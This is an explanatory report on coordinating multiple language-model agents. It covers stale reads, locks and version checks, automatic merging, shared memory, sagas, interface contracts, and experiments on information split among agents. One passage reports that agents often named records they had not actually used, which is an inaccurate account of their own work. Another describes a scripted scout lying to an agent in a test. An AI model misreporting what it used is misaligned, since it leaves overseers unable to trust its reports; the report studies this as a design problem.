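
A method can prevent stale work and still leave a task undone. In the editor-reviewer team, both methods discarded the reviewer's work in every session. The model had already generated that work, so the user paid for a review that never reached the document.

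Locks cost about the same as no protection for two of the teams. For the support-ticket team, where several stages competed for the same records, locks cost 62% more with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Khan gives the upper limits as 1.6 and 2.3 times the unprotected cost. With Claude, the typical session took 21.4 seconds with locks and 10.5 without protection. These teams were small, and Cursor found that waiting gets worse as more agents need the same record.

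Version checks added fewer tokens. A comparison of averages found no difference in token use from unprotected runs in any team. A more sensitive comparison, which matched sessions with the same random seed, found that the planner and executor used about 8% more tokens. The experiment used simulated tools, and each save had a preset 5% chance of being refused, so the 8% would not apply to a busier system.

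A further experiment shows how the cost grows. Khan varied the number of agents and records to produce refusal rates from 9% to 93%, and fitted a line to the results:

extra tokens = 0.1% + 108% × refusal rate.

Each refusal therefore adds about one repeated piece of work. If the store refuses a quarter of the attempts, the job uses about 27% more tokens. Developers can estimate the extra tokens from the refusal rate in their own system, although this relationship comes from artificial tasks and one small model, GPT-4o-mini. Locks added almost no tokens in this experiment, but they made agents take turns, and the estimated running time grew several-fold with 16 agents. Version checks therefore suit work with few conflicts, while locks suit work where conflicts are common and repeating a long generation would use many tokens.

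In the sessions that snapshot isolation missed, an agent read an old ticket but wrote nothing. These sessions raised no error and cost the usual amount. Serializable snapshot isolation also checks read-only work, which closes this gap. Khan gives a computer-checked proof that it prevents stale generation even when an agent only reads. But the pilot ran only the weaker check, so it may underestimate the cost of the stricter one.

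### Withdrawing work that relies on a cancelled plan

A version check happens only when an agent saves its work, so it can't help if a plan is valid then but cancelled later. Khan tested a store that also records which work relied on which. A planner saved a plan for a support ticket, an executor read it and saved a result, and a supervisor then decided whether to cancel the plan. If it did, the store also withdrew the executor's result.

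The test covered 200 sessions with each of three model families, and the supervisors cancelled a total of 120 plans. Khan replayed each session's content with and without the protection. The executor's result remained in the store after its plan was gone in all 120 cases without the protection, and in none with it.

The perfect score follows from the design, because the store automatically withdraws anything that relied on a cancelled plan. The test shows that this works with real models' decisions, but not that the models became more careful. The executor's result survived only in the 80% of sessions where the supervisor kept the plan. In the other 20%, someone would still have to make a new plan and carry it out, because the store only removes work.

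### Working out what an agent has read

A store can check only the reads it has a record of. When the checkout subagent saves its own file, a simple version check covers only that file, so it misses any change to the price file, which the subagent read but did not edit. Agents could list everything they used, but they might leave something out.

S-Bus, which Khan presented in May 2026, builds the list automatically. Agents fetch records from a server over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. Each time an agent fetches a record, the server adds the record's name and version to a log for that agent. When the agent submits a change, the server does the following:

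1. It briefly blocks all other writes.
2. It compares the other records in the agent's log with their current versions, and refuses the change if any of them differ.
3. It checks that the record the agent wants to change is still at the version the agent expected.
4. It saves the change, raises the version number and allows other writes again.

After a refusal, the agent fetches the current records and tries again. The developer doesn't have to add any coordination code to the agents.

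Khan tested S-Bus with four agents designing a data pipeline. Each agent wrote one part, such as storage or monitoring, and read all four. With the check off, 590 of 639 saved changes (92%) relied on an outdated version of another agent's part, compared with none of 638 with the check on. The server refused nearly half of the attempted changes, rejecting about 15 and accepting about 16 in each trial.

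The 92% refers to outdated reads, but Khan did not measure how many of the designs suffered. A separate experiment suggests that many outdated reads are harmless. In 600 runs, four agents worked on separate parts of coding tasks, and a language model judged every result coherent, with or without the check.

When four agents wrote to the same record, the check seemed to make the result worse. The judge found contradictions in all 90 results with the check and in 77 of 90 without it. Without the check, agents overwrote one another, and only a quarter of their contributions survived. With it, agents retried refused writes, and about half of the contributions survived, along with the disagreements between them. For example, one agent might set a portfolio's share of equities to 65% and the next might set it to 60%. Khan recommends that agents take turns in such cases. Nobody had compared the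 judge's coherence ratings with human ones, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Sharing one record also leads to many retries. If the server refuses a fraction *q* of attempts, and refusals are independent, an agent that may try *K* times succeeds with probability 1 − *q*^*K*. With 16 agents, *q* was 0.856. An agent allowed five attempts would succeed 54% of the time, and it would need about 20 attempts to reach 95%. Refusals often come in bursts, so the number needed could be higher.

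Ordinary databases can provide the same protection as S-Bus. Khan set up PostgreSQL and Redis to make the same checks, and in 809,710 attempts in total, none of the three systems accepted a change that relied on an outdated read. S-Bus has the advantage of recording the reads automatically.

The log works less well when agents rely on memory. In one test, only 26.1% of the records that influenced an agent's step were fetched during that step, and the rest came from earlier in the conversation. However, the server keeps earlier fetches in the log, and by the time agents saved, it contained 99.8% of the records they reported using. These reports are unreliable because agents often named records they hadn't used. The log also omits anything that reaches an agent by another route, such as its brief or a message from another agent.

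### Merging every edit automatically

Another approach is to accept every edit and combine them. Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs), which some collaborative text editors use, do this without locks. Each agent edits its own copy, and each edit carries an identifier that determines where it goes. Once all the copies have received all the edits, they are identical, even if the edits arrived in different orders. If two agents insert text on the same line, both insertions remain.

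This property, called convergence, guarantees that agents end up with the same text, but that text can still be wrong. In the shop example, a CRDT would keep both pieces of code that divide the price by 100, so every agent would have the same faulty program.

*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) used this method to build small web applications with Claude Sonnet 4.5. One agent wrote an outline with gaps, and up to five others filled the gaps at the same time. To claim a gap, an agent wrote its name next to it, waited 50 milliseconds and checked that its name was still there. If two agents claimed the same gap, the merging rules kept one name.

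Agents may not wait long enough before checking for competing claims. Pugachev reports that half of all updates took longer than 50 milliseconds to reach the other agents, and 5% took longer than 200 milliseconds. An agent could therefore check before another agent's claim arrived, and both could start work. The proof that only one agent wins assumes that the copies already agree when the agents check.

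Pugachev ran six tasks 50 times with agents working in parallel and 50 times in sequence. Parallel work was 13.1% slower overall. It was 21.1% faster for a noughts-and-crosses game but 39.4% slower for a program that displays algorithms. The parallel agents often wrote more code, nearly three times as much for the algorithm program, which probably explains much of the delay. Pugachev points out that they were faster per character in five of the six tasks, but a user has to wait for the whole program. Both arrangements used the same CRDT store, so the experiment doesn't show whether a lock or a version check would have been faster.

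No edits were lost, but some conflicted, with problems such as duplicate definitions and mismatched data types. Pugachev read 60 of the 600 runs and estimates that these conflicts affected 5% to 10% of runs. But the same inspection gives rates of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, which cannot average 5% to 10%, so the true rate is unclear. Even with these conflicts, the parallel code had fewer compiler errors for its length in five of the six tasks.

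A language model could try to merge changes by meaning instead. Khan had GPT-4o-mini merge 45 pairs of conflicting changes, then repeated each merge with the same instructions. In two-thirds of cases, the two merged versions shared less than 60% of their words. The wording can differ without changing the meaning, but a developer could not count on getting the same result twice. Merging also took 4.4 seconds on average, while refusing a change and having the agent try again took 2.4 seconds.

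### Memory that tracks authors, audiences and replacements

Many agents share facts through a memory service that they search by meaning. A search may return an old fact and its replacement together, with nothing to show which is current. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger et al., 2026) describes a service that records who wrote each entry, who may read it, what it came from and whether a newer entry has replaced it.

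They tested MemClaw, a commercial service of this kind. Three of the five authors work for Caura.ai, which makes MemClaw, though they did report several faults. They did not compare it with any other service, and a test program made all the requests, so the results don't show whether agents make better decisions with it.

An agent without permission to read another team's entries could still fetch one if it had the entry's identification number. The server had identified the agent but checked only that both teams belonged to the same customer. After the company fixed this, the server refused all 36 forbidden requests and allowed all 36 permitted ones. Searches also returned entries that the searcher should not have seen. This happened in 72 of 164 searches in one test, but in none of the 80 searches in a different test.

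To test whether an entry's origin could be traced, the test program wrote 50 chains of four entries, each derived from the one before. It later followed all 50 back to their start and found the right author at every step. An orchestrator could use such chains to find everything that relied on a false report. But the test program recorded each link itself, and an agent might not always do so.

**Replacing outdated entries.** The program wrote pairs of contradictory facts, such as two different locations for the same service. When the store accepted both, it marked the older one as outdated in 90 of 90 cases, within about six seconds. Over all 200 attempts, it detected 49% of the contradictions, because a duplicate filter had refused 206 of the 400 writes. The filter treats sentences that differ only in a place name as near-duplicates. If it refuses the newer one, the store keeps the old fact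 and presents it as current. Some refusals came from repetitive test sentences, so the filter may refuse fewer writes in normal use. A store should check for contradictions before it discards duplicates.

In a test with eight facts, a new entry in the shared store appeared in the first search after the write finished, a median of 0.83 seconds later. The write typically took 1.8 seconds, and one in twenty took more than 4.9. In a larger test, 117 of 120 searches by teammates found the entry. The other three did not find it within 30 seconds because similar entries ranked above it. A subagent should therefore fetch its current goal by name rather than search for it.

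### Undoing actions and holding them back

Agents also act outside the store, and refusing a write doesn't undo those actions. If one agent has booked a hotel and another then fails to book the flight, somebody has to cancel the hotel. Database designers handle this with a saga, in which each step has a matching step that reverses it. If step 4 fails, the system reverses steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

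*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies this to agents. It records which steps depend on which, so it can reverse only the affected steps. It also stores important requirements outside the agents' contexts, and separate checking agents with very short contexts compare new plans with those requirements.

Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four planning problems in March 2025. One of their examples is a family dinner at 6 p.m. in Boston, where someone has to stay home while the turkey is in the oven. When a relative's flight was delayed, Claude 3.7 made a new plan that left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30, even though the original requirements were still in its context. SagaLLM instead goes back to the last saved state and combines the old requirements with the news of the delay before it plans again. The examples show how the method works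 but don't provide a failure rate, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

Each step in a saga takes effect immediately, so other agents can read a booking and rely on it before the system cancels it. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't really be undone.

The alternative is to hold an action back until it is safe. *Atomix* (2026) separates running a tool from making its effect final. For example, it holds an email until it confirms that work on the same resource has progressed far enough. It tracks each resource separately, so agents with unrelated jobs don't delay one another. In an informal comparison based on published descriptions, Khan concludes that Atomix, in its strictest configuration, prevents stale generation, causal cascades and reordered actions, while SagaLLM prevents only causal cascades. CodeCRDT, which was built for a different purpose,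 prevents none of the three.

*MemTX* (2026) applies a similar idea to beliefs. It distinguishes newly written records from committed ones, which agents may rely on when they act. Across five models, it scored between 0.756 and 0.956 on one set of tasks, compared with 0.556 to 0.622 for Collaborative Memory, a shared memory with access controls and a record of sources. The reason for the improvement is less clear, because removing any of four parts of the process, including one that checks whether the facts behind a belief are stable, changed the number of successful tasks by at most one. The strictest version of the rule that blocks risky actions also never took effect in the tests with language models.

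### Putting the goal in the store

Most of these designs check facts, but they can also protect a goal stored as a versioned record (see the previous section). For S-Bus to do this, every subagent would have to fetch that record. If the orchestrator copied the owner's request into each brief, the log would not record that the subagents had read it, and the server could accept work based on an old request.

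After a refusal, the system should also give the agent the new text, which Concord (described earlier) can supply, and make the agent redo its work. Khan tested a program that detected when an agent mentioned a record from memory and fetched the latest version for the agent, but did not make the model rewrite its answer. The log then listed the current version, so the server accepted the old answer. All 20 trials ended with the same errors as trials with no check.

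*Cordon* (2026) comes closest to checking the goal directly. Its rule for accepting a piece of work *T* at time *t* is

commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*ₜ) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*),

where *C*ₜ consists of the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the applicable policy. In words, the system may accept the work only if it fits what the user wants now, any outside effects *E* are still on hold, and the system can restore the local state, *W* and *D*, if something goes wrong. An agent that faithfully converted the public interface to cents would fail this test once the owner had changed the request. The difficult part is deciding whether work fits the intent. A program can compare two version numbers, but judging whether a code change respects "keep the interface in dollars" requires a good test or a reviewer.

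Two experiments described earlier come close to testing a versioned goal. PlanFence handled a requirement that changed between planning and action, but it checks only the requirements that the software declares relevant. Khan's store withdrew work based on a cancelled plan. That plan was in effect the executor's goal, but the supervisor did not replace it with a new one. The experiments with S-Bus, CodeCRDT and MemClaw did not test what happens when a user changes the goal.

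A developer can sometimes catch conflicts of meaning between changes to different records by requiring the changes to update a shared record too, like the total of hours described earlier. If the shop's plan had included a record of which file converts prices for the public interface, and each subagent had to enter its own file there before writing the conversion, the store would have rejected the second entry. That would have prevented the double division, but only if someone had foreseen that both subagents might write the conversion.

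## Can work be divided so that the pieces fit together?

Subagents can each do their own part correctly and still produce a program that doesn't work. Giving them separate files stops them from overwriting one another's work, but their assumptions can still conflict. In experiments, the pieces fit together much more often when the agents knew exactly what the others were changing, or when one agent did both parts.

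### Two correct pieces that clash

Suppose the shop's database subagent writes a function that looks up prices, and the checkout subagent writes code that uses it:

```python
# Database subagent
def find_prices(names):
    return [1999, 2499]

# Checkout subagent
prices = find_prices(["mug", "lamp"])
total = prices["mug"] + prices["lamp"]
```

The function returns a list, which holds values by position. The checkout code is written for a dictionary, which holds each value under a name, so `prices["mug"]` causes an error. Git reports no conflict because the two pieces are in different files. Each subagent's tests can also pass if the checkout subagent tested its code with a made-up dictionary of prices. The example is adapted from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

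This semantic conflict stops the program, but others produce wrong answers without any error. In an example from Xia and colleagues, one agent speeds up a price service by caching recent prices, and clears a cached price whenever the existing update function changes that price. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After a bulk update changes a price from 100 to 80, the service still returns the cached 100. Both functions accept and return the right types, so a type check would find nothing wrong.

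### Agents that can't see each other's changes

Xia and colleagues tested how agents cope when someone else changes code they rely on. In their artificial tasks, an agent wrote short pieces of code that called four existing functions. Meanwhile, a script changed up to four of those functions by renaming each one, adding a required argument or changing the type of result it returned.

Agents that could not see the script's changes wrote code that failed for every renamed function and every function with a new argument. When agents worked after the script and could see its finished edit, those failures disappeared, but changed result types still caused an average of 0.13 failures per run. A message of about 130 tokens describing the finished change worked nearly as well as seeing the edit, cutting the average number of failures from 2.50 to 0.04.

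The researchers then made the same kinds of change to 12 real functions in Django. When GPT-5.5 was told nothing about the change, its code failed after the merge in 105 of 108 runs (97%). When it received a message about the change, 19 of 108 runs (18%) still went wrong, partly because some of the changes no longer merged cleanly. The researchers let agents see the full finished edit only on the artificial tasks.

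The 97% doesn't measure how often parallel agents conflict in practice, because the script always changed a function that the agent had to use. On 417 pairs of real Django changes that people had reviewed and accepted, only one of 834 runs produced such a conflict. That figure is probably too low for unreviewed work, since developers may have made the changes compatible before accepting them. The messages were also better than most subagents would get, because they accurately described a finished change, while an agent in the middle of its work can only describe its plans.

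### Two requirements in one codebase

ParallACT, a test by Mediratta and colleagues, gives two agents different requirements for the same code, as if two developers had each made a request without knowing about the other. It has 155 pairs of requirements. In complementary pairs, the two parts must agree on an interface, as in the list and dictionary example. In contradictory pairs, both requirements affect the same code, and simply combining two separate solutions fails. For instance, one developer wants sorting to ignore capital letters and another wants an option to sort in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same line, although a single line could meet both requirements.

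The table gives the share of pairs in which the final code met both requirements. It covers Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. For parallel agents, the researchers tried three ways of merging the work and counted a pair as a success if any of the merged versions passed.

| Arrangement | Contradictory | Complementary |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requirements | 62% | 86% |
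| An orchestrator with both requirements and a subagent for each | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents in parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| The same, but each knows the other exists | 26% | 60% |
| The same, with free messages | 20% | 63% |
| The same, with messages at set checkpoints | 22% | 71% |
| The same, with messages and the other agent's requirement | 56% | 83% |

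Six combinations of open-weight models and coding tools showed a similar drop when two unaware agents replaced one informed agent. Their average scores fell from 60% to 19% on contradictory pairs and from 72% to 53% on complementary ones.

The orchestrator did far better than the unaware pair, probably because it had both requirements and could see where they met. But with the open-weight models, it averaged 46% and 59%, well below a single agent.

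Lack of skill doesn't explain most of the drop. Pairs of parallel agents met both requirements in only 38% of contradictory cases, even when each agent could run the tests for its own requirement. A single agent with both sets of tests did so in 98%. In 53% of the parallel agents' failures on complementary pairs, the two agents' changes merged cleanly but didn't match on a name, a function's arguments or the shape of the data.

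*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same code and told them they were teammates who could message each other. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 25% of pairs produced code in which both features worked, roughly half the rate for a single agent building both. The tasks deliberately involved overlapping code, so this rate too applies to difficult cases, not ordinary work.

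Larger teams did worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline would be expected if each extra agent added another feature that had to work. But if every feature succeeded independently, 68.6% with two agents would imply about 57% with three and 47% with four, which is a smaller decline than the one measured.

### Why messages helped so little

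In Khatua and colleagues' tests, messages between agents reduced the number of textual merge conflicts but made no significant difference to success. The agents used them mainly to agree on who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed the values their code should use. Khatua and colleagues call agreement about lines spatial and agreement about values semantic.

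The agents in Mediratta and colleagues' study more often discussed the right thing, the code that both requirements affected. They did so in 88% of conversations about contradictory pairs and 76% of those about complementary ones. But they read most messages too late or not at all. About a third went unread, and agents read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit. A system could fix part of this by putting each message directly into the recipient's context, but Khatua and colleagues' system already did that, so late reading is not the whole problem.

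Deciding who owned the disputed code helped much more. When each agent also had the other's requirement, the agents assigned an owner in 85% of conversations about contradictory pairs, and merge conflicts fell from 67% to 18% of runs. Runs with an assigned owner succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. In 15% of conversations, one agent took over both requirements and the other withdrew, which solves the problem by no longer dividing the work.

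Seeing earlier work can also lead agents to undo it. When agents took turns, giving them the history of each other's edits doubled the share of handoffs in which one overwrote the other's work, from 15% to 30%. Agents often compared the earlier edits with their own requirement, took them for mistakes, and replaced them. An orchestrator that shows a subagent another agent's changes should therefore also explain their purpose.

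### Planning who edits what

An orchestrator can try to prevent conflicts before anyone starts. Muku (2026), in *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, describes a planner that does this for a set of tasks. For each task *w*, it needs the set of files that the task will change, σ(*w*), and the set of interfaces that the task relies on, *c*(*w*). Tasks 1 and 2 conflict if σ(*w*₁) ∩ σ(*w*₂) is not empty, which means that both would change the same file. Task 2 depends on task 1 if σ(*w*₁) ∩ *c*(*w*₂) is not empty, which means that task 1 changes something task 2 relies on. The planner then does the following:

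1. If several tasks would change the same file, it makes the first task the owner and tells the other agents to put their work elsewhere.
2. If a task relies on an interface that is about to change, it gives the agent the new version in advance.
3. It groups tasks that don't share files so that they can run at the same time.
4. It merges each change before the work that depends on it.

Muku's test, NP-Bench, compares this planner with two alternatives, one with no coordination and one that warns an agent after a teammate makes an edit. The warnings were deliberately vague, like "a teammate may be editing this file". Nine scenarios used scripted agents. In the main test with real models, one agent renamed an invoice field and changed it from dollars to whole cents, while another wrote code to total the invoices.

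| Runs that merged cleanly and worked | No coordination | Warning after the edit | Advance plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Invoices, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Invoices, GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Invoices, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Assigning agents separate files keeps them from editing the same file only if the plan's file lists are accurate and the agents keep to them. Muku makes this point in reply to the objection that the result is true by definition and so proves nothing. In a test of whether agents keep to their lists, none of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents edited a file that the plan had put off limits, but with only five runs the true rate of straying could be as high as 43%. Muku also attributes some of Claude Haiku 4.5's failures, including a stray edit, to weak execution. The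 test did not cover whether an orchestrator can write accurate lists, because Muku wrote them by hand. An orchestrator would have to work out from a request which files a subagent will need, before anyone has explored the code.

The objection is therefore fair for the scripted scenarios, whose agents always did what the plan told them. It doesn't apply to the invoice task, where the two agents were already working in different files. Without a plan, their work merged cleanly but failed because the second agent didn't know about the new field, which also weakens the case for separate files. The plan gave that agent the field's exact name and unit, while the vague warning did not. As Muku acknowledges, the experiment can't show how much of the plan's benefit came from its timing and how much from its detail. Xia and colleagues' short messages suggest that the detail matters a lot.

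### Conflicts between agents with separate files

Even textual conflicts can occur between agents that edit different files. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) studied pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had open at the same time in real projects. In a sample of 715 pairs, 167 had textual conflicts. In 79 of those (47.3%), the two pull requests changed none of the same files.

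This can happen when agents start from different versions of a project. A pull request lists only the changes since its own starting point, but when merging, Git compares both versions with their last common ancestor. One agent's branch may therefore contain someone else's older changes to a file that the other agent is editing. Subramanian and colleagues could rebuild only 48 of the 79 pairs from a common starting point, and all 48 merged cleanly. The sample included unusually many pairs from different agent products, so the 47.3% figure may not hold elsewhere. But an orchestrator can avoid the problem by starting every subagent from the same version.

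In the larger collection, only 7.4% of 577,045 pairs of simultaneous pull requests changed any of the same files. In a simulation based on 97 projects, a system that predicted overlaps and delayed the later task avoided a median of 92% of them, but the work took 65% longer. Running everything in sequence took 167% longer. Git typically takes 0.02 seconds to try merging two branches, so trying merges often takes much less time than predicting which ones will fail. A clean trial merge does not show whether the code works, though.

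### Agents that avoid conflict by hardly sharing files

Some models separate their work without a plan. In the same set of experiments as the three agents on one server, Anthropic asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a browser-based fantasy game played with text commands. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. Each swarm ran for 12 hours.

Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged. It also scored each agent's code sharing by how much of each file other agents had written, giving more weight to files the agent had written more of. For example, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.18, and an agent that shared no files would score zero.

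| Model | Merged work | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Low, and fell steeply as the swarm grew | Agents worked in the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most pull requests | Very low; the typical agent kept its files almost to itself |
| Sonnet 5 | Most pull requests | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but they closed few and abandoned many after conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had far fewer such failures because their agents rarely worked on the same files. A high merge rate therefore doesn't show that agents have learned to work together. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined frequent merges with much shared code.

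Keeping to separate files can be reasonable, and Muku's planner tries to achieve it. But the game's parts had to work together, and every swarm produced a poor game, with unplayable speeds and an incomprehensible interface. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' poor taste, so it isn't clear how much the games would have improved with better coordination.

Anthropic also tried different instructions. In one version, it told the agents which teams to form, such as programming, art and play-testing. In another, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it. Neither made much difference. Cursor had more success when it put one agent in charge, but it also changed how workers received tasks and reported back. Naming an agent chief executive doesn't by itself give it a good way to divide the work or to find out when two parts don't match.

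### Agreeing on the interface first

If two subagents rely on each other's code, each needs to know what the other's code will look like. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested how much detail they need. Two Claude Sonnet 4 agents each wrote half the functions in a class, a unit of code whose functions share the same data. Chacón Sartori told one agent to prefer lists and the other dictionaries, then varied how much of the documentation they received.

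With full documentation, the combined code passed 58% of its tests, compared with 89% for a single agent without either preference. With only the names and arguments of the functions, the figures were 25% and 56%. Better documentation helped both arrangements but did not close the gap. The single agent had an advantage because it could also see the code that set up the shared data. In a separate analysis, Chacón Sartori attributed 11 percentage points to this hidden information and 16 to the difficulty of coordinating.

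The opposing preferences make this a harsh test. Copies of one model would probably clash less often, because they tend to make similar decisions. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch. But subagents can't rely on always making the same choice.

Chacón Sartori also had another agent combine the two halves. Given the full documentation, this agent raised the pass rate to 89%, the same as a single agent's. A list of the detected conflicts did not help. This suggests that an orchestrator can reconcile the halves if it has kept the full specification. However, the combining agent could rewrite any of the code, so the result may mainly show that one well-informed agent can write the class.

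Software can also enforce an agreement while the agents work. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent responsible for a module first writes a contract that lists the module's functions, their arguments and the form of their results. The system turns this contract into placeholder code, so other agents can build on the module before it exists. When the responsible agent submits its work, the system compares the code with the contract and rejects any mismatch it can prove. If the agent revises the contract, agents registered as users of the changed parts can't finish until they have read the new version.

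Xue and colleagues tested this with teams of three workers, using five models and three sets of programming projects. Teams with contracts passed an average of 52% of the tests. Teams that sent free messages passed about 41%, and teams with isolated copies and a manager that merged them passed about 48%. A single agent passed 47% and used fewer tokens than the teams with contracts. The system also passes on agents' discoveries about the code, so contracts may not explain all of the improvement. But the contracts did matter in practice, since in one series of runs the check found a violated contract in 54% of projects, and agents revised an interface that others relied on in 62%.

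Such a contract could have caught the list where the checkout expected a dictionary. It would not catch a price in cents where another agent expects dollars, because both are numbers. To catch that, the contract would have to include the unit, and a test would have to check it.

Someone also has to notice that an interface is needed. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* describes an attempt to rebuild the interpreter for the Lua programming language. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. A single agent's version passed 76 tests that the team's version failed, and 69 of these required the libraries to access a part of the core that tracks which functions are running. The division looked sensible because each library was a separate unit, but no agent provided that access or was responsible for doing so.

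### When separation is enough

Giving agents separate files is enough when no part relies on a decision made in another. This is often true of bug-hunting, and it was true in the early stage of Carlini's compiler, when agents fixed unrelated failing tests. Parts with circular or otherwise strong dependencies are better kept together. The manager agent in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives such files to the same worker and starts each other task only when the parts that task depends on are ready.

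Isolated copies protect unfinished work, but they don't make the finished pieces compatible. *Claim Plane* (2026), a proposal for coordinating coding agents, points out that a conflict exists as soon as two agents start from incompatible plans, even though Git can't report it until they have changed the code. Unless agents working in separate copies agree on what each will change, they won't discover the conflict until the merge, after both have used time and tokens on the work.

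An agreed interface is enough when it covers everything one part assumes about the other, including units and who performs each conversion. The orchestrator still has to leave time to join and test the pieces. In the Kimi Code run that Li and colleagues describe, the 20 subagents had separate files and a shared interface, but the orchestrator never reached the integration stage. One subagent had not written its command, and the final program reported the command as unrecognised.

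The tests also have to combine features from several parts. In one run of the Lua study's main experiment, an orchestrator rebuilding a compiler added an error check that wrongly rejected any text in quotation marks followed by a line break. Every line that imported other code ended this way. The orchestrator then ran 27 tests, but all used one-line programs, so none revealed the fault.

For the shop, the orchestrator could name the database subagent's price function in the interface subagent's brief, state that the function already returns dollars, and forbid any further conversion. It would merge the database work first, then request a price through the public interface to check that the code had not converted it twice.

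## How much is lost by splitting information among agents, and when is one agent better?

Agents that each hold part of the facts usually do worse than one agent that holds all of them. In one set of puzzles, two of the strongest models lost less than a tenth of their score when the information was split between two copies of the model, while the weakest models lost about half. But splitting the work can help when the parts are independent. On one set of financial research tasks, an orchestrator with subagents scored 81% higher than a single agent.

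### When each agent holds one decisive fact

Suppose the shop's owner asks four agents to choose between two payment companies, A and B. All four know three advantages of A and one of B. Each agent also knows one more advantage of B that the others don't. If every advantage counts equally, all four agents prefer A, because each knows three advantages of A and only two of B. But together they know five advantages of B, which makes B the better choice. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

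Anthropic gave groups of four agents problems of this kind about hiring, investment and buying property, with 400 trials per model. The agents discussed the options and then voted. In groups of Claude Mythos 5, a majority voted for the better option in about 85% of trials, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly in nearly every trial.

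The lower figures are about what guessing would produce. If a majority means at least three of the four votes, agents voting at random would produce a majority for the better option 31% of the time. Anthropic compares the result with research on people, whose discussions tend to settle on what everyone already knows. People often don't mention facts that only they have, or don't press them once the group seems to agree.

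An orchestrator that asked these four agents for a recommendation would get "A" from all of them. If it instead asked for every fact they had found, it could count the advantages itself. Anthropic's groups had no orchestrator, but the single agent's near-perfect score suggests that an orchestrator would choose well if it had all the facts.

### When one source is wrong

Anthropic also tested whether an agent notices that one of its sources is unreliable. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a simulated world it could not see. Four scripted scouts each described part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' areas overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

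As the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy at choosing routes fell to 0.62, while Mythos 5's stayed near 0.85. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

A subagent that reads an outdated file can mislead its orchestrator without lying. The orchestrator can notice the mistake only if another report covers the same fact. Giving each subagent a separate area avoids duplicated work but removes this check. For very important facts, it may be worth having two subagents investigate independently.

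Anthropic points out that making agents more sceptical would not fix both problems. It would help against the lying scout, but the agents choosing a payment company need to believe facts that only one of them can report.

### What two agents lose on a puzzle

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the loss on 32 kinds of puzzle that one agent could usually solve alone. They split each puzzle into two partial views, neither of which was enough by itself. Two copies of a model received one view each and exchanged messages until one of them ended the conversation, with a limit of 50 exchanges. The "tax" is

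tax = single agent's score with the complete puzzle − pair's score.

The tests covered 11 models, with 50 runs per model on each kind of puzzle. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than a single agent. The drop was 44% on mazes and other spatial puzzles, 24% on questions about relationships, such as family trees, and 15% on schedules and other puzzles with constraints.

The researchers also gave both partial views to a single agent, which had to combine them. This separates the difficulty of combining the information from the difficulty of communicating it.

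| Average score (1 is perfect) | Spatial | Relationships | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with the complete puzzle | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One agent with both partial views | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Two agents with one view each | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

A single agent kept 93% to 97% of its score when it had to combine the views itself. Most of the loss therefore came from having to work through conversation.

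Stronger models lost much less. GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 as a pair, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 alone and 0.87 as a pair. But GPT-5 scored only 0.71 to 0.76 when paired with GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker model. A strong orchestrator with much weaker subagents might have a similar problem, although these pairs worked as equals.

### Where the conversations failed

Sun and colleagues identified four points at which conversations went wrong:

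1. Grounding: an agent states something that neither view supports. In one street map puzzle, an agent swapped the rows and columns of its own map and listed walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected some coordinates but never questioned the walls, and the pair planned a route around them.
2. Querying: neither agent asks for the facts it lacks. In a logic puzzle, two agents took turns announcing clues for seven messages without asking a single specific question. They got one of 12 answers right.
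3. Integration: the agents act before combining their views. One pair agreed on the first move in a maze and then ended the conversation.
4. Re-derivation: an agent accepts an answer without working it out again. One agent proposed a route through a square that its own combined map showed as a wall, and it ended the conversation before its partner could check.

Two-thirds of the failed runs had at least two of these problems. A language model labelled the problems, and its labels matched those of human experts fairly well on the first three but less well on the fourth.

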